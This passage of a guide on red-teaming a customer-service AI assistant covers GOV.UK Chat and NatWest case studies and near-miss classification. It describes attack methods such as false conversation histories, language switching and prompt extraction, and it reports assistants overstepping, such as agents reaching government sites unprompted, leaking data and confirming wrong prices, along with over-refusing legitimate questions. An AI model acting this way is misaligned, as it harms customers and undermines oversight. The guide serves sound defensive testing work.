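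*Think Before You Act*, a paper from October 2026, tested a way to reduce such failures on a benchmark in which an assistant helps simulated phone customers with technical faults. The main failure in this benchmark is giving up too early. Before the assistant could transfer a customer or say that nothing more could be done, a second model compared the conversation with a checklist of troubleshooting steps. If the problem remained and a required step had not been completed, the software sent the decision back to the assistant once, with the missing steps attached.

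All eight assistants improved. With the added checks, the share of tasks Claude Opus 4.6 solved in all three attempts rose from 39.5% to 80.7%. But the software also checked other actions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the hand-over check. The gain also disappeared when a different language model played the customer.

The hand-over check was switched off for airline tasks because, in earlier trials, it had flagged 26% of the hand-overs in conversations that otherwise ended well. If a supplier added such a check, it might prevent some needless hand-overs but also obstruct some necessary ones. In the invented supplier's case, a customer who needs to tell a person about her ventilator should not have to work through a checklist about her meter first.

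### Abusive and off-topic replies

The tester succeeds if the assistant insults someone, swears, or does work unrelated to energy. Mitchell's examples include the delivery firm DPD's chatbot, which criticised the company, and the restaurant chain Chipotle's, which answered programming questions in March 2026. Chipotle's customers were not outraged, but the company was paying for answers unrelated to its business. Most failures of this kind are minor, but insulting a client who has just said she cannot afford heating would be serious.

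Some failures come from a company's script rather than the language model. Woolworths' assistant talked about its mother because the company had scripted it to sound more personable. An outside tester would probably have noticed within minutes that this was odd, though the script's writers presumably found it charming.

### Worse service for some clients

The gap between dialects that Seshadri and colleagues found is a good reason to look for unequal service, which takes at least two conversations to show. One tester reports a problem in fluent English, and another reports the same facts in a second language or in a panic. The testers succeed if the second client gets a worse result. In the invented supplier's session, the assistant transferred the client who wrote "ventilator", but it sends advice on efficient appliances to a woman who writes about "the machine for the breathing of my mother".

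A safeguard can cause unequal service. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant at the British bank NatWest that sorts reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments. Its filters block messages that aren't in English, and the paper lists this among the protections that worked. But if a frightened customer falls back on Polish, the block is a failure unless it directs them to someone who can help.

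Distress is also hard to score automatically. When a language model and the bank's experts gave yes-or-no ratings to the same conversations, they agreed 79% to 92% of the time on matters such as factual accuracy, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration, where a coin toss would give 50%. The invented supplier should use human judges for these conversations.

### Ordinary, confused and hostile clients

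Ofcom distinguishes how easily a normal user can get harmful content out of a model from how easily a bad actor can. For a client-facing system, it helps to treat confused clients as a third group. Moffatt asked an ordinary question and got a wrong answer, whereas the people who took over Instagram accounts were hostile.

The best recent example of a confused client is a 2026 case Mitchell describes, involving the toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap. The company e-mailed a customer that her 48 rolls for $66 would become 24 rolls for $69.50, mistyping 48 as 24. When she questioned the increase, the company's AI agent apologised for the unclear message but confirmed the wrong price. A hostile tester would probably have missed this failure, because he would have been arguing for a lower price and the agent's mistake was to confirm a higher one.

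The supplier should therefore have testers pursue each goal as an ordinary client, a confused client and a hostile client. When the goal is a refund, the ordinary client asks about an overcharge, and the assistant gets the sum wrong. The confused client gives her neighbour's account number and receives his refund. The hostile client claims that a staff member has already promised him the money.

### The trade-off between missed and needless hand-overs

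Recall and precision together measure how well an assistant balances missed hand-overs against needless ones. Recall is the share of conversations needing a hand-over that get one, and precision is the share of hand-overs that were needed. If the invented assistant transferred all 120 test conversations, its recall would be 100% and its precision 33%.

Atreya and colleagues report recall and precision above 90% for the bank's assistant. They measured both with a set of trigger phrases, which are probably easier to recognise than a need that a client describes in her own words. If the invented assistant scored exactly 90% on both, it would transfer 36 of the 40 conversations that need a hand-over and 4 of the 80 that don't.

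Precision would be much lower after launch, because far fewer than a third of real clients need a hand-over. If 2% do, 200 of every 10,000 conversations need one, and the assistant transfers 180 of them and misses 20. If it still transfers 5% of the others, the staff also receive 490 needless hand-overs, and precision falls to 27% even though the assistant has not changed.

How cautious the assistant should be depends on what each error costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule for a system that is unsure of its own answer. Let p be the probability that the answer is right, W the cost of acting on a wrong answer and L the cost of the staff time that a hand-over takes. Acting costs (1 − p) × W on average, while handing over always costs L. Handing over is therefore cheaper when

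p < 1 − L/W.

The assistant needs a higher confidence threshold for decisions where a mistake would do more harm. If a hand-over costs £5 and a wrong refund costs £20, the assistant should hand over whenever it is less than 75% sure. If a mistake could cut off somebody's ventilator, and the supplier values that harm at £50,000, the threshold rises to 99.99%.

Applied literally, the second threshold would send nearly everyone to the staff, since almost any client might have a ventilator she hasn't mentioned. But the formula leaves out the easier option of asking a question. When a daughter writes that her mother's pump runs all night, the assistant can ask what kind of pump it is. That takes a few seconds and removes most of the doubt, so testers should note whether the assistant asks before it decides.

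Language models differ greatly in how readily they hand over a decision. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel, and told them how reliable the available evidence was. They estimated that GPT-5-mini would hand over half the time when the evidence was 53% reliable, and GPT-5-nano when it was 91% reliable, though OpenAI released both models in 2025. Neither a model's size nor its design predicted how readily it would hand over. Telling GPT-5-mini that an error was four times as bad as a hand-over, and letting it reason for longer, raised its share of correct decisions from 64.7% to 87.1%. The study tested single decisions, not conversations with clients, but the differences are large enough that a supplier should retest for missed and needless hand-overs when it changes its model.

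Other goals conflict in the same way. Strict identity questions protect a client hiding from a former partner, but also shut out an elderly man who can't remember his account number. The supplier should have testers play both, and decide before the session how many failures of each kind it will accept.

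## How a test session runs

Before testing starts, the supplier's first step is to set the release criteria, which are conditions the system must meet before launch. These include limits on missed and needless hand-overs. Most of the later steps depend on an earlier one, but a session that skips a step can still produce a report that looks complete.

### Before the testers arrive

The invented supplier writes down four criteria and has a director from outside the project sign them:

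- The assistant hands over every conversation in which somebody depends on powered medical equipment.
- It hands over at least 38 of the 40 conversations that call for a hand-over.
- It makes no more than 8 needless hand-overs in the other 80.
- No tester obtains a forbidden refund or another client's data.

If the supplier doesn't set pass criteria before the session, it may choose them after seeing the score, even if nobody lies. For example, the session might end with 36 hand-overs out of 40 when the launch is due on Monday and the supplier has already paid for advertising. Somebody might then argue that 90% is enough because it would be a good mark in an exam.

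Deadlines affect such decisions. *Output guardrails* (2024) is a decision record from the team behind GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's assistant for questions about tax, benefits and other public services. Red teaming had exposed problems that the team didn't think it could solve by rewording the prompt, so it decided to add a filter that checks each answer. It chose a version that makes only one extra call to a language model, to leave enough time for testing before the next pilot. The team also accepted in advance that the filter would miss some inappropriate answers, because the pilot was closed. That is reasonable as long as someone reconsiders the decision before the assistant opens to the public.

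The criteria should also cover how many sessions the supplier may hold. An assistant that makes 90% of the necessary hand-overs has a 22% chance of reaching 38 out of 40 by luck, if the conversations are independent. Over three sessions, the chance that it reaches 38 at least once rises to 53%, even if the repairs between sessions don't improve it. A supplier that keeps testing until the assistant passes should therefore report the failed sessions too.

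Next, the supplier freezes the version, so the model, system prompt, filters, documents and refund software stay the same until the session ends. If an engineer corrects the prompt at lunchtime, the morning and afternoon conversations test different versions, and neither version gets a full session.

The documents a system searches are easy to forget when setting up a test. GOV.UK Chat searches about 100,000 pages, a number that changes daily, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in October 2025. The Chat team's *govuk-chat-opensearch* tools store dated copies of the searchable content, so the team can test on material that doesn't change. The official record also gives the exact release of the language model, including its date. The invented supplier should do the same, since a provider can replace the model behind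 a general name without the supplier changing anything.

Testers should use the interface that clients will use. If the supplier's chat window cuts off messages at 500 characters and a worried client mentions the ventilator at the end of a long message, the assistant never receives the word. Anyone testing through the engineers' console, which has no such limit, would miss this. *Support GOV.UK Chat* describes an app for the public and a separate web page on which government departments test the system. A pass on the web page is weaker evidence about the app than a pass in the app itself. The Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes how the service, which runs GOV.UK, adapted the assistant for phones after its web pilot and did further user research on that version.

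The supplier must also disconnect real payments, messages and records, or a successful test could take £50 from the company's bank account or put a false meter reading on somebody's bill. The supplier replaces them with imitations that accept the same requests and return the same confirmations without moving any money. If the real systems were only switched off, the assistant would receive an error message and apologise, and nobody would learn whether it would have paid. Hand-overs go to a separate queue with its own staff, so that real clients don't wait behind invented emergencies.

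AI systems can reach real organisations without anyone intending it. In 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had obtained access to US and Australian government websites without human direction, as Engadget's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* mentions. A billing assistant has far fewer ways to reach anything outside the test, but it may well be able to text a real client, so someone should trigger each kind of action once and check that nothing happened outside the test.

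The last check, on the day before the session, is of the log. Two colleagues hold a few rehearsal conversations, and a third person tries to reconstruct them from the complete transcripts alone. In the invented rehearsal, she finds that closing the chat window early deletes the last message. Without this check, the supplier would have lost the end of the conversations that testers quit in disgust.

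### What to tell the testers

The briefing covers practical matters such as the invented identities, the recording and the right to stop. Deciding how much to tell the testers about the system is harder.

Testers who know only what a client knows will ask what clients ask, in clients' words, which is a good reason to tell them little about the system. But testers have only a day to find a weakness, while clients will have months, and a client who discovers how to get undeserved refunds can tell everybody else. Giving testers inside information makes up for some of the time they lack.

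OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, inside access between May and August 2025. CyberScoop reports that the company supplied prototypes of its safeguards, models without any safeguards, internal policy guidance and access to its monitoring models. The work concerned biological misuse, where a missed weakness could do far more harm than a mistaken refund, so a billing assistant may not need the same treatment. But the GOV.UK Chat team, which keeps its prompts private, learned from its own testing that anyone who could read them would have a significant advantage in making the system misbehave. A company that relies on keeping its prompts secret should find out what happens if they leak.

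Information can also make testers worse at their job. A tester who has just read that the assistant must hand over for "powered medical equipment" is likely to type a similar phrase. She has picked up the builders' vocabulary, and perhaps the blind spot that the supplier hired her to avoid. She can't unlearn it, so the supplier should start by telling testers very little and add more during the day.

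In the morning, the invented supplier's testers know only what clients can read on its website. After lunch, they learn the four hand-over rules and are given failures to try to cause. The three specialists in adversarial testing also read the system prompt before their last three conversations. If only those nine conversations produce forbidden refunds, the fault is harder to find without the system prompt, but that doesn't mean it is safe to leave unfixed.

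### Free exploration and assigned goals

During free exploration, testers try whatever they like. This is the supplier's best chance of discovering a failure that is missing from its list. For example, one tester asks the assistant to settle an argument with her landlord about an unpaid bill, and it drafts the landlord a stern letter in the supplier's name, which none of the written failure goals covered.

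However, testers who choose what to try may all choose the same few things. Suppose a free conversation has a 2% chance of involving a client who is hiding from a former partner. There is then a 38% chance that none of 48 independent conversations involves one, and a 9% chance that none of 120 does. The supplier can expect only two or three such conversations among the 120, which is very few for a failure that could get someone hurt. Assigning goals guarantees that such subjects are covered, but a tester concentrating on a refund may not notice that the assistant has quoted last year's tariff.

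A session needs both free exploration and assigned goals, with free exploration first so that the goals don't influence what testers try. The invented supplier gives each of its 12 testers four free conversations and six with assigned goals, for a total of 48 free and 72 assigned.

This makes it harder to reach the 40 conversations that call for a hand-over, since nobody can know in advance what the testers will do in their free conversations. A coordinator who doesn't work on the assistant therefore reads the morning's 48 conversations over lunch and finds that 10 called for a hand-over. For the afternoon, she gives out 30 cases that call for one and 42 that don't, bringing the totals to 40 and 80. She divides the 30 equally among ordinary, confused and hostile clients. She assigns seven of the other 42 to each of the six remaining failure goals, which range from false promises to worse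 service for some clients.

### The timetable

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Three weeks before | A director signs the release criteria |
| One week before | Engineers freeze the version and connect the imitation payment system |
| The day before | Colleagues rehearse, and the supplier checks the isolation and the log |
| 9:30 | First briefing |
| 10:00 to 11:20 | Four free conversations each |
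| 11:20 to 12:20 | Lunch, while the coordinator counts the hand-over cases |
| 12:20 to 12:40 | Second briefing, with the hand-over rules and failure goals |
| 12:40 to 13:40 | Three assigned conversations each |
| 13:40 to 14:00 | Break, while the specialists read the system prompt |
| 14:00 to 15:00 | Three more assigned conversations each |
| 15:00 to 16:00 | Debrief |
| The next three days | Staff read the transcripts and rank the findings |
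| The following two weeks | Engineers repair the faults and replay the failed conversations |
| After that | Twelve new testers hold a second session |

Each conversation gets 20 minutes, including five for notes. GOV.UK Chat took an average of 10.7 seconds to answer a question, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). At that speed, a tester who spends a minute reading and typing per exchange can complete about twelve exchanges in the remaining 15 minutes. That is just enough to test the case of a client who mentions her ventilator in her tenth message, which a ten-minute slot would be too short to cover.

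The builders spend the day in another room because they will want to help, which would distort the result. For example, if the assistant mistakes a feeding pump for a heat pump, an engineer looking over the tester's shoulder might say, "Try giving it the full name." She does, the assistant hands over, and the conversation counts as a pass, although a client at home would have had no engineer to prompt her. Explanations can also distort the result. If an engineer says that a strange answer is only due to the test account, the tester may not report it, whether or not he is right. The coordinator can fix a frozen screen but doesn't discuss how to interpret the assistant's answers.

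Before each conversation, the tester writes a line about what she will try and what she expects the assistant to do. Afterwards she writes what happened. She records her expectation first because people adjust their expectations to fit what they see. For example, a tester plans to ask about her neighbour's account and expects a refusal. The assistant withholds the neighbour's address but mentions that he is up to date with his payments. Without her note, she might decide that the assistant had protected him quite well. The notes also give the supplier a count of attempts that doesn't depend on the system's own filters.

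Testers should finish their notes before the debrief, or they will start to confuse each other's conversations with their own. The discussion can then reveal faults that no single tester could see. For example, the assistant might have promised one tester a call back within the hour and another a call back in three days, and each answer sounded reasonable on its own. The coordinator also asks what testers gave up on, since an attempt that ran out of time may be worth assigning to somebody in the next session. If builders attend, they may ask questions but not defend the assistant.

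### Ranking, repair and replay

Staff first group the findings by cause. Five reports about hoists, feeding pumps and other machines may all come from one vague line in the prompt, while two similar complaints about refunds may have unrelated causes. Staff then rank the causes by severity, and those of equal severity by how many clients are likely to encounter the fault. A supplier that skips the ranking will probably fix easy faults first, such as the assistant writing limericks, and launch with serious ones unfixed, such as recommending a night tariff for a feeding pump.

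A repair should remove the cause of a failure, not just change the answer to the sentence the tester typed. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) rules out one-off fixes for particular queries because the assistant has to work across hundreds of thousands of pages. Its team also aimed for each change to improve at least one of six qualities without harming the others: faithfulness to the retrieved content, relevance, factual accuracy, completeness, reliability and safety for the government's reputation. The invented supplier would fail that test if it told the assistant to hand over to staff whenever a client mentions a pump. That rule would protect the woman with the feeding pump, but it would also send every heat pump owner to the staff.

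Engineers then replay the failed conversations. One successful replay is weak evidence that a repair worked, because a language model may give different answers to the same message. A failure that still occurs 30% of the time has a 70% chance of not appearing in a single replay, but only a 4% chance of not appearing in nine. The supplier should also replay conversations that went well, since a repair can break them. GOV.UK Chat's team has software for this, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, which typically sends stored user messages to one component of the system and compares the output with the expected output.

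Long conversations are harder to replay. If the repaired assistant gives a different second reply, the tester's recorded third message may answer a question the assistant never asked. One solution is to feed in the original exchange up to the point of failure and check only the next reply. This tests the repair at that point but not whether the repaired assistant would still reach it, so a person should also play the same client again from the start.

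Finally, new people test the repaired system. The first twelve testers have learned which phrases the assistant understands, and the engineers have spent two weeks studying what those testers did. If the same people came back, they would mostly check whether the problems they reported had been fixed. New testers try approaches that the engineers haven't studied. The supplier applies its release criteria to this second session because clients will get the version tested in it. It should therefore recruit 24 people at the outset, include people with experience of medical equipment in each group of twelve, and keep the second group away from the first session's findings.

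### GOV.UK Chat, from prototype to release

GOV.UK Chat went through many of these steps over almost three years. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes five phases, each lasting a couple of weeks, that followed the first prototype of July 2023. The first three were internal and included red teaming, in which colleagues from across government tried their hardest to make the system misbehave. They found some ways, and the team added safeguards. Like the invented supplier's colleague from another team, these testers were outside the project but worked for the same organisation, in this case the government. About a dozen users tried the fourth version, and the team invited 1,000 to the fifth phase.

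In a survey with 157 responses, nearly 70% of users found the answers useful. But the answers weren't accurate enough for a government website, and some users trusted them too much because they came from GOV.UK. The team kept improving the system and testing it on limited groups.

Red teaming continued as the system changed. Before the first large pilot, in November 2024, experts at HMRC, the UK's tax authority, also scored the accuracy of its answers, according to the Government Digital Service's *We’re running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024). The service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024), posted the same day, admits that jailbreaking, which means manipulating a language model into producing inappropriate or harmful content, had happened in internal testing and could happen again.

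In that pilot, 10,136 users asked 23,838 questions on the web. The AI Security Institute and a separate IT health check then tested the system's defences against jailbreaking. DSIT records that both sets of testers found it resilient overall but warned that nobody could guarantee every attempt would fail. In October 2025, the team began a second pilot with 641 users, who asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in a test version of the GOV.UK app. Over the whole project, accuracy rose from an early 76% to 90%. The assessors set a strict standard, and many answers they marked as inaccurate covered only part of the question.

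The release was gradual too. The team added the assistant to the app on 26 March 2026 without announcing it, and watched how people used it. By the official launch on 14 May, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users that month. A serious failure in April would have affected a small fraction of those users.

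The team reports 508 jailbreak attempts across the pilots and says that its safeguards stopped every one. In March 2026, the government told the House of Lords much the same about the October pilot, in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It is unclear how the team would have counted an attempt that succeeded without anyone noticing.

The team's technical documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, describes how the system recognises an attack. A language model judges whether the user's question is a jailbreak attempt and returns a pass or a fail. After the assistant has written an answer, another check looks for forbidden content. If the team counted a message as an attempt only when one of these checks rejected it, the safeguards stopped 100% of attempts by definition. For example, if users made 520 attempts and 12 got past both checks, the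 team would have counted 508 attempts and 508 blocks, although the true block rate was 97.7%.

The team doesn't explain how it identified the 508, and it had other ways to notice a successful attack. Automated monitoring flagged possible problems for people to review, and the team keeps a private tool, *govuk-chat-monitoring*, for identifying unintended responses. Staff also read conversations, and in the web pilot they reviewed and scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs, 4.5% of the total. If they chose those pairs at random, a single unnoticed success had a 95% chance of being left out. So the figure is good evidence that the safeguards stop the attacks they detect, but weak evidence that there were no others.

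A planned session can avoid this problem because the testers know what they tried. If the invented supplier's testers note 60 attempts at manipulation and its filter reports 55, staff know to look for the other five. GOV.UK Chat's red teamers could have checked the team's detector in the same way, but the team has not published such a comparison.

Blocking attacks also doesn't make the answers to honest questions accurate. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) tried the assistant in May 2026, after its release, and described the results in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). Some answers were good, but the assistant said that someone who gave a house to their sister would owe no capital gains tax, although the tax rules generally treat such a gift as a disposal at market value. It also told a person with a £33,000 pension that they didn't need to repay their winter fuel payment, which would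 be wrong if other income took them over £35,000. The group's tests, which used a much smaller sample, suggested an accuracy below 90% on tax. *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (Horton, 2026) mentions similar complaints from Dan Neidle, a tax expert. The team had already used experts from HMRC, so bringing in specialists before launch reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them.

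Filters can also block legitimate questions. Flanagan, a writer for the consumer organisation Which?, asked how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate and got no direct answer in three attempts, even after rephrasing the question as the assistant had suggested. The team designed the assistant not to give advice, so it may have intended some of these refusals. But in July 2024 the team had already named wrongly blocked answers as something to watch in the pilot. A supplier that counts only successful blocks will miss this problem, so the invented supplier's criteria also limit needless hand-overs.

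### NatWest's fraud assistant

GOV.UK Chat does not hand users over to staff, though some pilot users wanted it to. NatWest's assistant exists largely to send people who report fraud, scams and disputed payments to the right team. Atreya and colleagues tested the assistant with simulated customers, experts and a red team.

The bank had no suitable chat logs, so it built simulated customers from old phone calls. A language model received a call's transcript and details of the customer and transaction, then played that customer in a chat. This produced about 3,000 cases with known outcomes. The assistant classified them more accurately than the bank's phone menu, with gains ranging from 20.0% using Claude Sonnet 3 to 30.6% using GPT-5. These gains are hard to interpret because the bank doesn't publish the menu's accuracy. For example, if the menu was right half the time and the gains are relative,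 the best version would have been right about 65% of the time.

Subject experts then chatted with the assistant themselves in three rounds of testing. They judged it on ten measures, including compliance with financial rules, empathy and whether it acknowledged what the customer said. In their tests, accuracy improved by 16.0% on average, less than with any of the models in simulation. The simulated customers may have been too easy to deal with, as other studies found. But the bank also used the experts' comments to improve the assistant, so the early rounds may have lowered the average. When the assistant changes during testing, an average over several rounds may not describe any version that customers will use.

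The assistant hands over customers who, for example, want to end the chat or show signs of being vulnerable. The bank doesn't publish its criteria for judging whether the assistant's precision and recall of over 90% are good enough. The invented supplier would reject an assistant with a recall of exactly 90%, because it would miss four hand-overs and the limit is two.

The study's red-team exercise is its most useful part for a supplier planning a similar exercise. Testers worked through a web interface like the one intended for customers. They posed as malicious users who supplied false conversation histories, manipulated code, switched languages or tried to extract the assistant's internal reasoning. After they found weaknesses, the bank changed the filters' instructions and how the system handles input. It then replayed the original attacks automatically, and the repaired system resisted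 them.

This is the right order, and the replay is much better evidence than an engineer's assurance that the fault is gone. But the bank describes the exercise as internal, doesn't say how many testers or attacks there were, and mentions no second group of testers after the repairs. A replay repeats attacks the engineers already knew about when they made the repairs. The next attacker will probably use different wording, and the study doesn't test whether the new filters would stop that.

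## What a near miss is, and why it looks like a success

A near miss is a conversation that ended acceptably only by luck, or because of something that nobody designed to prevent the harm. Suppose one of the invented supplier's testers asks for a £40 refund that she has no right to. The assistant agrees and sends the request, but the imitation payment system has crashed, so no money moves. The payment records show no refund, so by the test's criteria she hasn't caused a failure. If the supplier counts only failures, it will group this conversation with the ones in which the assistant refused.

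### Two questions about each result

Staff can avoid this mistake by asking whether the result was acceptable and, if so, whether the intended safeguard produced it. The answer to the second question can be yes, no, or "not applicable" if the assistant made no error and the safeguard had nothing to stop.

| Class | Acceptable result? | What produced it? | Example: a tester asks for an undeserved refund |
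|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | No | Does not matter | The assistant pays her £40 |
| Caught failure | Yes | A safeguard built for this harm stopped an error | The assistant tries to pay her £80, and the refund software enforces its £50 limit |
| Sound success | Yes | The assistant followed its instructions | The assistant checks her account and declines |
| Near miss | Yes | Luck, or something built for another purpose | The assistant tries to pay her £40 while the payment system is down |

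Other fields often use a broader definition. In a report for the US Department of Defense, Nana, Schleeter and colleagues (2025) define near misses as events that could have had serious consequences but had few or none. The blocked £80 payment would count. One definition from American medicine likewise includes harm averted by chance, prevention or mitigation. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, use a narrower definition, "chance-dependent good outcomes".

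The supplier needs a narrow definition because it learns different things about its protection from a caught failure and a near miss. After the £80 request, it knows that the limit works, although it should still find out why the assistant tried to exceed it. After the £40 request, it knows of nothing that would reliably stop the payment. If the payment system is down 2% of the time, an average of 49 in every 50 such requests that the assistant accepts at random times will be paid.

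### Four hard cases

If the assistant also told the tester that her £40 was on its way, the conversation is a near miss for the refund and a failure for the false promise. Staff should therefore classify each harm in a conversation separately.

In another conversation, the assistant wrongly says that a client can reclaim a late fee within 60 days. The tester doesn't believe it, because she happened to read the fee rules that morning. This is still a failure rather than a near miss, because the success condition was a false statement that a reasonable client could act on, and most clients won't have read the rules.

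A dangerous answer that the assistant corrects two messages later is harder to classify. Suppose it advises a woman with an oxygen concentrator to switch everything off at the wall overnight, then tells her to leave the concentrator on. This is a failure despite the correction, because she could have read the first answer, switched off the machine and gone to bed. If the mistake had been a wrong date for next month's price change, the delay would have harmed nobody, and the classification would depend on why the assistant corrected it. If the supplier's built-in check of earlier answers found the mistake, it would be a caught failure. If the assistant corrected itself only because the tester happened to ask "Are you sure?", it would be a near miss.

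Finally, suppose the assistant writes a reply containing another client's address in Cock Lane. The output filter, which the supplier built to stop insults, blocks the reply because it contains a rude word. This is a near miss because the filter would have let through an address in Church Lane. For the same reason, it is a near miss when swearing triggers a hand-over that the client's medical equipment should have triggered.

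Before the session, the supplier should write next to each failure goal which safeguard it expects to stop that failure. Otherwise, if an insult filter happens to stop a data leak, the engineers may argue that this counts as a success because a filter did stop it. If the entry for data leaks names an identity check, it will be clear afterwards that the insult filter was not the expected safeguard.

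### Near-miss reporting in aviation and medicine

Airlines learned the value of near misses after one airline's warning failed to reach another. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew had a dangerous incident and reported it to their company, but no system existed for sharing such reports with other airlines (NASA, 2021). That December, TWA Flight 514 crashed in similar circumstances, killing all 92 people aboard. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, started a reporting programme in May 1975. It then asked NASA to act as a third party because pilots might not trust a programme run by the body that could punish them, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA.

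NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. It collects voluntary reports of unsafe events and hazardous situations from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others. By December 2023 it had received 2,068,784 reports, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the reporter for details. Staff remove everything that could identify the reporter, destroy the original report and put selected reports in a public database. They also send warnings to organisations that can fix the problem, since NASA has no power to do so.

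One 2023 warning concerned a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while waiting. The pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed it going in different directions. The FAA arranged to correct the charts without waiting for a collision.

Pilots who report events get limited protection from punishment. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the pilot reported the event within 10 days, did not break the rule deliberately and has no violation on record from the previous five years. The waiver does not cover accidents, crimes or events that reveal a lack of competence. The FAA offers it because it regards reporting as a sign of a constructive attitude that tends to prevent future violations.

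American medicine has borrowed the idea. NASA helped the Department of Veterans Affairs set up a confidential reporting system for its hospitals, and a 2005 federal law lets hospitals and doctors report errors, near misses and unsafe conditions to specialist safety organisations. The law generally keeps those reports out of lawsuits, because doctors have good reason not to write reports they expect to be used as evidence against them.

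The invented supplier depends less on voluntary reports, since it records every test conversation. But some near misses happen outside the chat. Suppose an engineer forgets to disconnect the real payment system, and a colleague notices only because he came in early. The engineer will be more likely to report this if it doesn't count against her. *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (BYU News, 2014) describes research that supports this expectation. Peter Madsen, a business professor, studied in-flight anomalies from two decades of NASA's unmanned flights and found that people were less likely to report near misses when the agency put less emphasis on safety.

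### Why people judge near misses as successes

Even when people know about a near miss, they may draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure, depending on the version of the story. Participants gave the near-miss manager credit for good luck. They rated that manager much like the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from those of the manager who failed.

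A second set of studies tested whether near misses also change what people do. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed two groups data about failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. Across these studies, people who had near-miss information were more willing to choose the riskier option.

This could be a sensible response, because somebody who doesn't know whether a bridge is safe learns a little each time a lorry crosses it safely. Statisticians call this Bayesian updating. Dillon and Tinsley considered that explanation but concluded that people felt safer even when their estimate of the probability of failure stayed the same. In the supplier's case, a manager might accept that the payment system is down only 2% of the time and still find it reassuring that no money was lost.

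Later studies found a similar effect with natural disasters. Newswise's *disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes research from 2011 in which risk professionals and members of the public took fewer precautions after near misses involving floods or hurricanes. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) reports an experiment about a hurricane threat. Participants who were told about an earlier near miss that did no damage were less likely to protect themselves than those who knew of no near miss, or who knew of one with obvious bad consequences. The harmless near miss made people more optimistic but did not change their general appetite for risk.

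The way someone describes a near miss therefore matters. Tinsley and her co-authors call a near miss "resilient" when people take the escape as a sign that they are safe, and "vulnerable" when they take it as a sign of danger. The supplier could report the same event as "no unauthorised refunds" or as "the assistant approved an unauthorised refund, and a crash stopped the payment".

The second wording is better because it removes the false reassurance, but it may not make managers especially cautious. AIHA's *interpreting near misses*, a commentary on this research, says that people who hear about a vulnerable near miss take about as many precautions as people who hear about no near miss. The supplier therefore still needs a rule about what happens after a near miss.

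Most of this evidence comes from one group of researchers and concerns decisions about missions or storms, not software launches. Kirshner (2021) reports four further studies in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* and links the effect to base-rate neglect, the habit of giving too little weight to how often something generally happens. On this account, a vivid escape distracts people from the odds. Putting the odds next to the story in the report might therefore help, though a supplier would have to test whether its own managers paid attention to them.

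### Heinrich's ratio

Near misses matter if they point to future accidents, but they don't necessarily predict how many. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that of every 330 accidents of the same kind, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers often draw this as a triangle. Many have concluded that they can predict serious accidents by counting minor ones, and that preventing minor accidents will reduce serious ones in proportion.

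Nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because his original records have not survived. Other counts have produced different ratios. In 1993, researchers at Britain's Health and Safety Executive found seven minor injuries and 189 accidents without injury for each injury that kept somebody off work for more than three days.

We also have no reason to expect the same ratio for every hazard. Most people who trip on an office carpet get up unhurt, but someone who trips at the edge of a roof could die. A company could replace its carpets and halve its accidents while leaving the roof as dangerous as before. Similarly, ventilator users might be no safer if the invented supplier stopped its assistant from writing hundreds of limericks.

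Heinrich's supporters can fairly reply that his claim concerned accidents of the same kind. A trip that ends in a bruise may well have the same cause as one that ends in a broken hip. Tinsley argues that organisations can prevent disasters by learning from the near misses that come before them. But investigators find those near misses by looking back from a disaster, so they don't see the many that led to nothing and can't work out the ratio of near misses to disasters.

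The number of reports is also an unreliable measure of danger. NASA's system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, but the increase does not show that flying became 22 times as dangerous. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference article, advises caution about any statistical claim based only on how common such reports are.

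What survives of Heinrich's idea is that a near miss shows a path to harm, though not how often harm will follow. For the £40 refund, the expected number of wrong payments in a year is

attempts × probability that the assistant agrees × probability that nothing stops the payment.

Suppose the assistant agrees to 30% of requests for undeserved refunds and the payment system works 98% of the time. If clients make 100 such requests a year, the supplier can expect about 29 wrong refunds, costing about £1,200. If they make one a year, it can expect one wrong refund every three or four years. The near miss in the session would look the same in both cases. Testers can't show how often clients will make these requests, because testers make them on purpose.

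### A short record form

A record of a near miss needs four answers. For the address in Cock Lane, the supplier's staff might write:

- **What happened?** The assistant wrote a reply containing another client's address.
- **What prevented harm?** The output filter mistook the street name for an insult and blocked the reply.
- **Did anyone design it to prevent this harm?** No. The supplier expected the identity check to prevent leaks, and the check did not work.
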